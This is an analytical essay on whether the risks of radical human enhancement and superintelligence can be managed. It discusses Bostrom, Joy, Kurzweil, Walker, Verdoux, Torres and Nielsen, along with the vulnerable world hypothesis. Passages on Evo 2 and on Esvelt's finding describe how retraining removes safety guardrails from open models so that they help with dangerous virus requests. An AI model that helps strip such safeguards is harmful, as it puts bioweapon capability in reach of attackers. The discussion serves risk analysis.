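# Can the Risks of Enhancing Humans or AI to Superior Capability Be Managed in Practice?

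## What it means to say the risks can be managed, and four ways to deny it

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human abilities. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in the 1950s, and in 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded an international association to promote the idea. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, groups the movement's aims into very long life, very high intelligence and very great wellbeing. Some transhumanists expect to achieve these through genetics and drugs, others by joining human minds to computers or moving them into computers.

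Radical enhancement means raising human abilities far above what any human has had. Thomas cites Bostrom's 2008 suggestion that at least one capacity must significantly exceed anything people can do now. Coffee and spectacles don't meet that threshold, but a treatment that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old easily would. Bostrom (2026) calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would then live for about 1,400 years on average.

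A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. It would far outperform the best biologists at biology, the best lawyers at law, and the best experts in nearly every other field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it excels only at chess.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be one. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counts outcomes in which people survive, such as a stable world regime that permanently blocks technological progress. The two world wars do not qualify, because humanity recovered from them. Bostrom points out that they barely show on a graph of world population.

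### The assumption in its strongest form

Advocates of enhancement usually assume that foresight, research and regulation can reduce its dangers enough for the benefits to be worth it. They seldom claim that enhancement is safe, and *Not Too Risky. How to Take a Reasonable Stance on Human Enhancement*, which defends it against its critics, grants that nobody reasonable can deny the risks. Their assumption is about mitigation, which means reducing the probability or severity of a harm without necessarily removing it. It is therefore compatible with some residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation.

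In an early essay on transhumanist values, Bostrom set three conditions for the project to go well. Global security comes first, because an existential catastrophe would end the project. Technological progress has to continue, since most of the tools do not exist yet. Access also has to be wide, so that ideally everyone, and not just the rich, gets the chance to go beyond present human limits. The second and third conditions can conflict with the first, because the research that produces the tools can also produce hazards, and wide access gives more people powerful tools. The project therefore needs someone to manage the risks as well as technological progress.

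In a 2026 paper, Bostrom makes a more aggressive case for superintelligence by denying that going without it is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

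The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, not a risk Bostrom recommends. The calculation deliberately leaves out future generations. It also leaves out how people value extra years or wealth, which can change the answer a great deal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth from AI. The planner accepts very little, however fast the growth, if people's gain from extra consumption shrinks quickly as they consume more, but accepts much more if it shrinks slowly. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

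Another problem with relying on the surgery argument is that a large risk can be worth running even if no one can make it smaller. For example, a patient may be right to accept a bad surgeon if the alternative is death.

### Why a low risk has to keep falling

Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 1% a year and stays there. The chance of surviving one year is 0.99, so the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.99^100, or 0.366. The chance of catastrophe within the century is therefore about 63%, and it passes 50% after 69 years. Cutting the risk tenfold, to 0.1% a year, only delays catastrophe, and the chance still reaches 63% after a thousand years. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that any constant yearly risk above zero makes the probability of surviving forever exactly zero.

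A falling risk behaves differently. Let it start at 1% a year and halve every decade, so that each of the first ten years carries 1%, each of the next ten 0.5%, and so on. The decades then contribute roughly 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, a series that never adds up to more than 20%. Eubanks has a handy measure for this, which he calls "years at risk": the number of years at the starting level that would carry the same danger as the whole infinite future. Here the number is 20, and 1 − 0.99^20 comes to about 18%. That is the total over all future time. (If the risk slides down smoothly instead of dropping once a decade, the total is about 14%.)

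*What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) on why it matters that existential risk keeps falling. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, Ord writes, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If it started at 1% but fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because good institutions built now would lower the risk in later centuries too. The post adds that a constant risk is tolerable if it is small enough. At one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be only about 1%.

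None of these starting figures is a measurement. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for the whole century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and that they relied heavily on subjective judgment. Spread evenly over the century, they come to 0.1–0.2% a year.

For AI, a constant yearly figure is probably the wrong way to describe the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which builds up month by month, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Spreading the same advances over more months leaves step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, so delay helps only if people use the extra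 time to make the systems safer. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from existing models continues.

### Four denials

Critics can give four separate reasons for rejecting the assumption that the risks can be managed. They can argue that no method exists, that people would not apply one wherever it matters, that it would come too late, or that it would add dangers of its own. We can test each of the cases that follow against these four objections.

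The most direct denial is that humanity lacks the technical capacity, meaning a method that would reduce the risk if people applied it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a global ban. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls himself an optimist but also says that nobody is near a convincing programme for making the world safe from what superintelligence might discover. He is wary of relying on foresight, too. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that a form of lithium was inert. Thomas criticises transhumanists for treating technology as a tool that enough logic and rigour can turn to any end.

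*Not Too Risky* replies to this sort of pessimism. Critics of enhancement often forecast irreversible disaster without giving data, and some follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that when people don't know what will happen, they should heed the gloomier prophecy. The paper questions what supports the gloomy prophecy if prediction is that poor. This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know that enhancement will end in ruin, but a weaker one to Jonas himself, because his rule requires only high stakes and ignorance. The objection also doesn't supply a method.

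Even if a method exists, humanity may lack the institutional capacity to get everyone who matters to adopt it, enforce it and maintain it. Nielsen's example is Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers left out the viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the resulting model did very badly when users asked it for human-infecting viruses. The safeguard worked, but the developers also released the model and its training code to the public, so anyone with the skill can train it further on the missing viruses. Companies working on gene therapy have a legitimate commercial reason to do so. Nielsen expects armed forces and companies to build versions without safeguards, whatever safety measures are available. Thomas complains more broadly that transhumanists discuss technologies in the abstract and neglect the capitalist economy that will determine how people use them.

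The calculation for years also applies to actors. If a hundred laboratories each run an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes it is again 63%. If 95 adopt a perfect safeguard, the other five still leave about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Partial adoption therefore helps a lot here, but it stops helping if the reckless work moves to those five. Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the extreme version of this worry, some future technology would make devastation almost certain without far stronger government.

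Another objection is that a good method can arrive too late, even if everyone would use it. Nielsen observes that defences against new threats often need the cooperation of a whole society, and institutions move more slowly than the technology that creates the threats. The obvious answer is to delay the launch, and Bostrom's 2026 paper models how long a delay is worthwhile for people now alive. In most of his cases the best delay is at most a few years. Longer delays are worthwhile when the initial risk is very high and safety research advances slowly but steadily. Very fast research would soon finish the work, while very slow research would reduce the risk little as people went on dying of other causes. Never launching is best only when the risk is extreme and research achieves almost nothing.

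On this point, the disagreement between Bostrom and the advocates of a ban is closest to one that evidence could settle. Much of it depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be if someone built it today, and how quickly safety research is reducing that danger. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

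The last way to deny that the risks can be managed is to argue that the remedy is itself dangerous. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause on AI could backfire. For instance, it could drive the work underground or into military programmes, and the apparatus for enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism. Nielsen has a similar fear about surveillance, which has done much for fire safety, aviation and nuclear security but gives those who run it power over the people they watch. Even sharing safety techniques might backfire. Binder finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so making the gamble somewhat safer may tempt them to take it.

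In the case of human enhancement, some philosophers argue that people need biomedical help to become moral enough to survive their own technology. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, himself a transhumanist, answers that a programme urgent enough to save the world would have to override people's wishes, and that this points towards totalitarian rule. Nyholm, in *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, accepts that worry but complains that Sorgner says too little about the dangers that prompted the proposal. Both have a point, and rejecting a remedy does not remove the original risk. Relinquishment, which means giving up a technology because of its dangers, is not automatically the cautious choice either. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. That depends on his view of humanity's potential, which someone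 who sees little value in becoming posthuman need not accept.

### Impossible, or beyond present capacity

"The risks cannot be managed" may mean that managing them is impossible in principle, as building a perpetual-motion machine is, or that nobody can do it now, as nobody could transplant a heart in 1900. The first claim is stronger and needs something like a proof, while the second needs a survey of what people and institutions can currently do and can go out of date.

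They also support different policies. If control is impossible in principle, the natural conclusion is permanent relinquishment. If it is only out of reach for now, that supports a moratorium, an agreed halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Writers do not always separate the two claims. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, yet by Bostrom's account they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so they presumably think control is only out of reach for now. Nielsen warns against concluding that a problem has no solution because nobody sees one yet. But in the same essay he calls powerful and stably aligned AI (AI whose goals and conduct reliably match what people intend) an oxymoron, because others can always remove the guardrails. That is a claim about what people will do, and it falls well short of a proof.

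The assumption fails in practice even if only the weaker claim is true. If superintelligence arrives in ten years and developing a way to control it takes thirty, we won't be able to control it when it arrives, even though control is possible in principle.

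## The argument that enhancement is the least dangerous course

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy asked researchers to give up the most dangerous work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Nine years later the philosopher Mark Walker started from much the same fears but argued that, if technology is about to put the destruction of civilisation within many people's reach, the safest course is to make better people.

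### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Joy mostly feared things that copy themselves. An atomic bomb takes scarce materials and large industrial plants, so only governments have built one, and it explodes once. An engineered virus might take little more than knowledge, and it would keep multiplying after its release. Joy therefore considered the new technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, as The Register (2000) reported.

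The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers, and he agreed with most of Joy's account of them. *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) predicts that a routine biotechnology laboratory will soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But Kurzweil rejected Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of technology. He argued that giving up a field would mean giving up its cancer treatments too, and he thought it would be economic suicide for any country that tried. Miniaturisation also leads to nanotechnology in many industries at once, so no one could stop it by shutting down a single project. And a ban would push the work underground, leaving the expertise to the least responsible people.

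Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Nanotechnologists would continue their work but agree not to build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment, and would avoid replicators that contain their own instructions. Under Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, each device would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, whose operator could refuse to send them. Regulation, surveillance and technical defences would provide further protection. But Kurzweil admits that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology as it stands, because organisms carry their own DNA. The safeguard was therefore unavailable in the field where he and Joy expected trouble first.

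He offered computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. They copy themselves too, yet he estimated that the damage they do is less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that viruses seldom kill anyone, and answered that people would fight lethal replicators much harder. They probably would, but computer security improved through a long run of attacks that people survived and studied. That makes it a poor guide to a danger whose first serious instance people might not survive.

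Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science offered a different reassurance in an exchange of letters, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He wrote that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology follows the ratio of good to evil people, which hardly changes. Even if he's right, this doesn't answer Joy, because the same one murderer in a million can kill far more people with a plague than with an axe.

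The transhumanist writer Max More put the case against Joy most bluntly in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies. More called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought enforcing it would create a dystopia.

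In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed on a response after scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. In a joint *New York Times* article, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*, they called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a "new Manhattan Project" on defences against viruses. The proposed limits were a very narrow form of relinquishment, and they came too late for the 1918 genome, which was already public.

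### Walker's three options

Walker's essay "Ship of Fools", published in the online magazine *The Global Spiral* in 2009, replies to the complaint that transhumanism is a reckless experiment. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes its thesis that creating posthumans may be very dangerous, but not trying is more dangerous still, because a future with only humans will probably end in extinction. By posthumans Walker means beings whom technology has made so much smarter, happier, longer-lived and more virtuous that they amount to a new genus. First Things commented dryly that people can apparently save humanity only by getting rid of it themselves.

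Walker reaches his conclusion by elimination. He begins with relinquishment, in a passage quoted in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009). To be completely safe from genetic engineering, people would have to stop new research and destroy the existing tools and knowledge. Walker compares this to American Prohibition, which failed partly because everyone knew how to brew and could get the equipment. Amateurs known as biohackers were already experimenting with DNA in 2009. Relinquishment would also have to be worldwide, and no country with advanced genetics would disarm without assurances that all the others were doing the same.

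Under the next option, which Walker calls "steady as she goes", people keep developing technology for the world around them but ban its use to redesign human beings. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama holds a similar view because he thinks equal rights depend on a nature that all humans share. Walker objects that Fukuyama has no answer to dual use, the fact that a tool for curing people can also be used to kill them. Even under the ban, a laboratory could use such tools to produce a plague.

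The remaining option is to create posthumans. Walker thinks our fears about the misuse of technology come down to fears about stupidity and viciousness, since a catastrophe would be either a blunder or a crime. He concludes that posthumans would be the best leaders for such a dangerous period because they would be the brightest and most virtuous available. A critic in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and ethics, finds this close to a tautology, since wiser and better beings would of course act more wisely and better. It remains an open question whether the project would produce such beings.

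### Verdoux's version, premise by premise

Philippe Verdoux is a pseudonym. In December 2009 Phil Torres, the philosopher now known as Émile Torres, described the Verdoux paper as their own. In *Rational Capitulationism*, Torres (2009) uses the same name for the position as the paper does. A rational capitulationist denies that technology has made human life better overall, expects the future to be grim, and supports transhumanism anyway.

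Verdoux concedes, as the paper's first premise, that the transhumanist programme would make humanity more likely to destroy itself. Before 1945 there were one or two categories of existential risk, chiefly the impact of an asteroid or comet. A list that Bostrom drew up in 2002 has 23, most of which come from technology. Verdoux calculates a 12- to 23-fold increase in the number of categories over the century from 1945 to 2045. They also wonder about an "existential risk singularity", a point at which new dangers appear so fast that disaster becomes practically certain.

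The second premise is that every alternative would almost certainly increase the likelihood of self-destruction more than transhumanism would. Verdoux adopts Walker's objections to relinquishment and to "steady as she goes", and stresses that both would drive research underground. Verdoux also considers anarcho-primitivism, the proposal to abandon industrial society and live as hunter-gatherers. It follows from the premises that anyone who wants the smallest increase in danger should choose transhumanism.

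Verdoux adds a positive reason for enhancement. Human knowledge has grown so fast that each person now understands a smaller share of it, which makes it harder to foresee how technologies might go wrong. Drugs, neural implants and tissue grafts could produce minds able to think through such problems. Verdoux suggests that no one would be better suited to control these technologies than cognitively enhanced posthumans.

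### What a count of risks can tell us

Counting categories of risk doesn't measure their probability. Splitting "engineered pandemic" into "deliberate" and "accidental" adds one to the count without increasing the danger. Twenty-three independent risks of 1 in 100,000 add up to only about 0.02%, far less than a single risk of 10%. Four of the 23 entries on Bostrom's list are versions of "something unforeseen", which is sensible to include as a worry but odd to count.

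Verdoux acknowledges that more risks don't necessarily mean a higher probability of catastrophe, so they also collect estimates. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half. The philosopher John Leslie gave a 30% chance of human extinction within 500 years, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that intelligent life will not survive the present century. Verdoux sees a rising trend in these estimates. But Kennedy was estimating the chance of a war, which humanity might have survived. Leslie's figure, spread evenly, is about 7% a century, and the roughly sevenfold gap between his estimate and Rees's looks like disagreement between two people rather than a trend over time. Verdoux also concedes in a note that people who expect catastrophe may be more likely to write books about it.

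The argument that danger is accelerating has another gap, as Torres admits in the shorter piece, because defensive technologies may grow as fast as the risks. Torres says they deliberately focused on the risks to assess the possible drawbacks of advanced technologies and act appropriately.

None of this refutes the first premise. Nobody could destroy civilisation before nuclear weapons, and a programme that speeds up powerful technology plausibly adds to the danger. But this premise counts against enhancement, while the case for enhancement depends on the second. A tally of modern risks isn't enough to establish which course adds the least danger.

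### Is every alternative worse?

Verdoux rejects anarcho-primitivism because the Earth could not feed its present population by hunting and gathering, and the suffering would be morally repugnant. That is an excellent reason to reject it, but it doesn't support the intended premise, because it doesn't show that a return to hunting and gathering would make extinction more likely than transhumanism would.

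The claim about underground research needs a fuller calculation than Walker, Kurzweil or Verdoux gives. Verdoux asks who would argue that an amateur poses less of a risk than a professional in a controlled laboratory. Even if nobody would, the total danger also depends on how many people do the work. If a ban cut the number of researchers from 10,000 to 100 and made each remaining researcher ten times as dangerous, the total danger would fall by nine-tenths. If 5,000 remained, it would rise fivefold. Walker's comparison with brewing suggests that the second case is more likely for cheap genetic tools. The comparison is less convincing for technologies that need rare equipment or large teams.

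Walker and Verdoux also apply a double standard. They reject relinquishment because nobody knows how to carry it out, but nobody knows how to make a wise and benevolent posthuman either. A commenter on the *New Atlantis* post made this point and added that the wisest and best people don't run the world now, so it's unclear why artificially improved ones would.

Suppose that without enhancement the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and that enhanced people would halve it. Enhancement then makes survival more likely only if the risk of catastrophe from developing it is below about 11%, since 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.10 is just under 0.20. If the chance without enhancement is only 2%, the limit falls to about 1%. Children with altered genes also need decades to grow up and reach positions of influence. If half the original 20% comes before then, they can reduce only the other half, and the limit falls from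 11% to about 6%. These figures are only illustrations. Walker has to insist that a human-only future will probably end in extinction because, if the danger were modest, enhancement would rarely be worth the risk.

### Options missing from the list

An argument by elimination works only if it considers every option, and this one omits a temporary moratorium. Verdoux discusses moratoria only as a way of relinquishing entire fields. A temporary halt only has to slow most of the work until a vaccine, a detector or a set of safety rules is ready, rather than suppress knowledge forever, so it can be useful even if some work continues. Biologists managed something like this in the 1970s. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety guidelines.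 This shows that a temporary halt can work in a small community with little money at stake, but not that it would work among commercial or military rivals.

Another omission is Bostrom's differential technological development, which would change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and holding back dangerous ones. For example, people would try to develop broad antiviral treatments before cheap tools for designing viruses become available. Joy and Kurzweil's joint 2005 proposal takes this approach by combining limits on publishing dangerous sequences with a large defence programme. Differential development also avoids some of Walker's objections to relinquishment, because a treatment can protect people in countries that refuse to cooperate, and no one has to destroy existing knowledge.

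Verdoux mentions the strategy only to say that it might help against foreseeable dangers but would do little against unforeseen ones. That's a fair objection, and dual use adds another difficulty, since a viral genome may help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. But every option has unforeseen dangers, and radical enhancement surely has more than most. Someone who accepts Bostrom's strategy could even treat enhancement as a possible protective technology and compare it with vaccines and detectors on cost, speed and side effects, which Walker and Verdoux don't do.

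The list also treats human enhancement as all or nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), distinguishes radical enhancement from moderate enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to the present human range. A drug that gave an average student the memory of the best student in the country would be moderate. Agar opposes radical enhancement largely because he thinks it would cut people off from much of what they value in a human life, but his distinction also matters for safety. The philosopher Jon Rueda argues that radical genetic enhancement could speed up the conversion of humans into a new species, which moderate enhancement needn't do.

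Allowing only moderate enhancement might also supply much of the benefit Verdoux wants. Verdoux ends the case for smarter risk managers by saying that "person-engineering must not be wholly restricted", which such a policy would satisfy. Verdoux could reply that some problems are beyond any human mind, as grammar is beyond a chimpanzee, and perhaps some are. But ordinary people already understand quite well the difficulties that Walker lists, such as mutual distrust between countries and tools that anyone can buy, and have failed to solve them.

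### Could posthumans do more harm than we can?

Walker's argument also depends on his view that humans have almost reached the limit of their capacity for evil, so posthumans would probably have little more of it than we have or soon will have. This view has some merit. A death toll can't exceed the number of people alive. If humans can already kill nearly everyone, greater intelligence could raise the worst possible death toll only slightly, and a chance of greater wisdom looks like a good trade.

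The critic in *The New Atlantis* suspects that Walker lacks imagination, because the end of human civilisation may not be the worst that could happen. Advances in neuroscience could open up new kinds of pain and degradation, and some transhumanists want to remake nature itself. The critic also doubts that we would recognise posthuman virtue as virtue, any more than a cat understands that its owner is being kind by feeding it less. If posthumans replaced human civilisation, they would hardly have led it to safety.

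Even if posthumans could do nothing worse than cause extinction, their intelligence could make extinction more likely. A person who wants to kill everyone might have one chance in a thousand of succeeding, while a more intelligent person with the same aim might have one chance in ten and so be a hundred times as dangerous. Walker's premise also assumes that humans already have the power to cause extinction or will get it soon. If they don't, posthumans might be the first to have it. Walker therefore has to argue that posthumans would be much less likely to want to kill everyone, which requires both cognitive enhancement and moral bioenhancement (the use of biological means to improve people's motives) to work.

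### Torres's change of mind

In 2009 Torres called their support for transhumanism tentative, and they have since become one of the movement's fiercest critics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper in which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the drive to build human-level AI back to the eugenics tradition.

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, attacks an argument that closely resembles Walker's. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that merging with machines would be humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence. Torres replies that the rich would keep the merge for themselves, and that uploading a mind to a computer would produce a new species and make ordinary humans obsolete. Torres accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants but objects to technology that would replace the human condition, a position fairly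 close to Agar's.

Torres has also changed their mind about what people can prevent. In 2009 they thought relinquishing a whole field or banning all human redesign was "entirely implausible". Now they believe there is still time to stop the merge through protests, boycotts and regulation. The 2026 article doesn't explain how these would reach everyone able to do the work, which was the difficulty Walker originally raised. But leading AI companies are fewer and easier to find than Walker's biohackers.

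## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide prevention

Walker doubted that anyone could police amateur biologists all over the world. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom concludes that this would take constant surveillance of everyone and a global authority able to overrule any state. He does not recommend either, because in the paper he gives one reason in their favour and says little about the reasons against.

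### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have begged his colleagues not to publish, but he would have had to tell them the secret to persuade them. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would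 try to guess why. It could confiscate glass, but some pieces would remain for years. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

The idea is less absurd than it sounds. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Bombs are expensive mainly because the material they need is scarce.

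The hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent nearly every act that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
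- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, more than twice the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. A loss on this scale would still be far from extinction, and survivors might rebuild.

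### Four kinds of vulnerability

The easy bomb illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. An attack that is harder to carry out can still threaten civilisation if it does enough damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but if the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to get both nuclear and biological weapons.

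In a "safe first strike" (Type-2a), only powerful actors can cause the destruction, and they have strong reasons to. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Mutual fear could then have started a war neither side wanted.

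In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), greenhouse gases would be on course to warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. This could happen without any powerful actor. Each driver or farmer would add almost nothing to the total and would have an ordinary reason to carry on.

In "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), a physics experiment turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the Earth. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong, as they were at Castle Bravo. Bostrom specifies that even a well-coordinated world would have gone ahead, mistakenly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. Surveillance and world government offer little protection against this kind of accident, since the authorities would have approved the experiment.

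### Why giving up technology and changing motives fall short

Bostrom considers four general remedies. One is to halt technological development, but this would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which he considers an existential catastrophe in itself. He finds it more reasonable to give up particular lines of work. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power doesn't justify making nuclear weapons easier to build. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, objects that companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey a ban while North Korea and Iran ignored it.

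Selective restraint sometimes happens. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes how biologists gave up work towards mirror bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of the normal ones, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. The biologists had seen the danger in advance, which people can't count on. Differential technological development can also buy time, but Bostrom doesn't think it is enough where defence remains much harder than attack.

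Another remedy is to change what people want. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. Suppose the number could be anywhere from one to ten thousand, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between half the old total and the old total. That range covers about 0.3 of the four tenfold steps, so the chance is about 7.5%.

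Greater altruism has a similarly narrow effect on dangers like warming. Suppose a harmful act saves each person some fraction of their income, and civilisation collapses if half the world does it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt enough people. If the threshold were 1% and people became twice as altruistic, raising it to 2%, they would avert disaster only when the saving fell between those figures. Changing motives looks more useful for preventing a first strike, because only a few governments have to change. Two superpowers would have much less to fear if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

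### What effective policing would require

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. A system that stopped 99% of them would miss at least 80. To miss fewer than one, it would have to stop about 99.99%. Civilisation might survive if 80 people each destroyed a city, but missing even one person would be too many if that person had a pathogen able to kill billions.

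Bostrom imagines one such system, a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and programs monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways someone could use the system.

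Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. At that hypothetical price, monitoring 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion a year. The number of officers needed would depend heavily on how often the software raised false alarms, which he doesn't estimate. One false alarm per person per decade would give officers about 2.2 million recordings a day. If each recording took five minutes to check, about 23,000 people working eight-hour shifts could check them all. One false alarm per person per week would require about 12 million people.

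### What global governance would require

Domestic surveillance can't prevent a safe first strike, because the danger comes from the states that run the surveillance. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make wars worse, as the modern state's power to tax and conscript did. Preventing a first strike would require an authority that could forbid destructive use of the technology, inspect every country and enforce the ban against states with strong reasons to defect. That authority would also have to force states to monitor their own citizens, even if they refused out of respect for privacy. For the purposes of the hypothesis, a dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would count as such an authority.

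The record of international efforts to control dangerous technologies isn't encouraging. The nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and Bostrom estimates that they spent well over $10 trillion on their arsenals. The danger was widely accepted, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better precedent. But Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that DuPont, the largest maker of those chemicals, had spent years looking for substitutes and stood to profit from the switch. A state asked to give up a decisive weapon would have no comparable gain to offset its loss.

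Waiting for a clear warning may not work either. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill. Governments would then have days or hours to put in place a surveillance network that takes years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the network in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

### Which superior abilities would be dangerous?

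Superior ability makes mass destruction easier for individuals when it replaces scarce expertise, as AI does most directly. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an existing open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen accepts that people could have found the information in other ways, though perhaps more slowly. He worries more that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of cheap destructive technologies, and guardrails that others can remove wouldn't prevent that.

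Raising human intelligence would probably take effect more slowly. Suppose that designing a terrible weapon takes a normally distributed ability found in 1 person in 10,000. Raising everyone by one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, would bring the weapon within reach of about 1 in 300, roughly 33 times as many people. More people could also design defences, so this calculation alone doesn't show which side would gain. Nielsen thinks brain implants and genetic enhancement would probably add to the danger, because greater understanding brings greater power whether the mind is biological or artificial. Longer life or better moods would help people build weapons much less, although the genetic tools used to achieve them might help.

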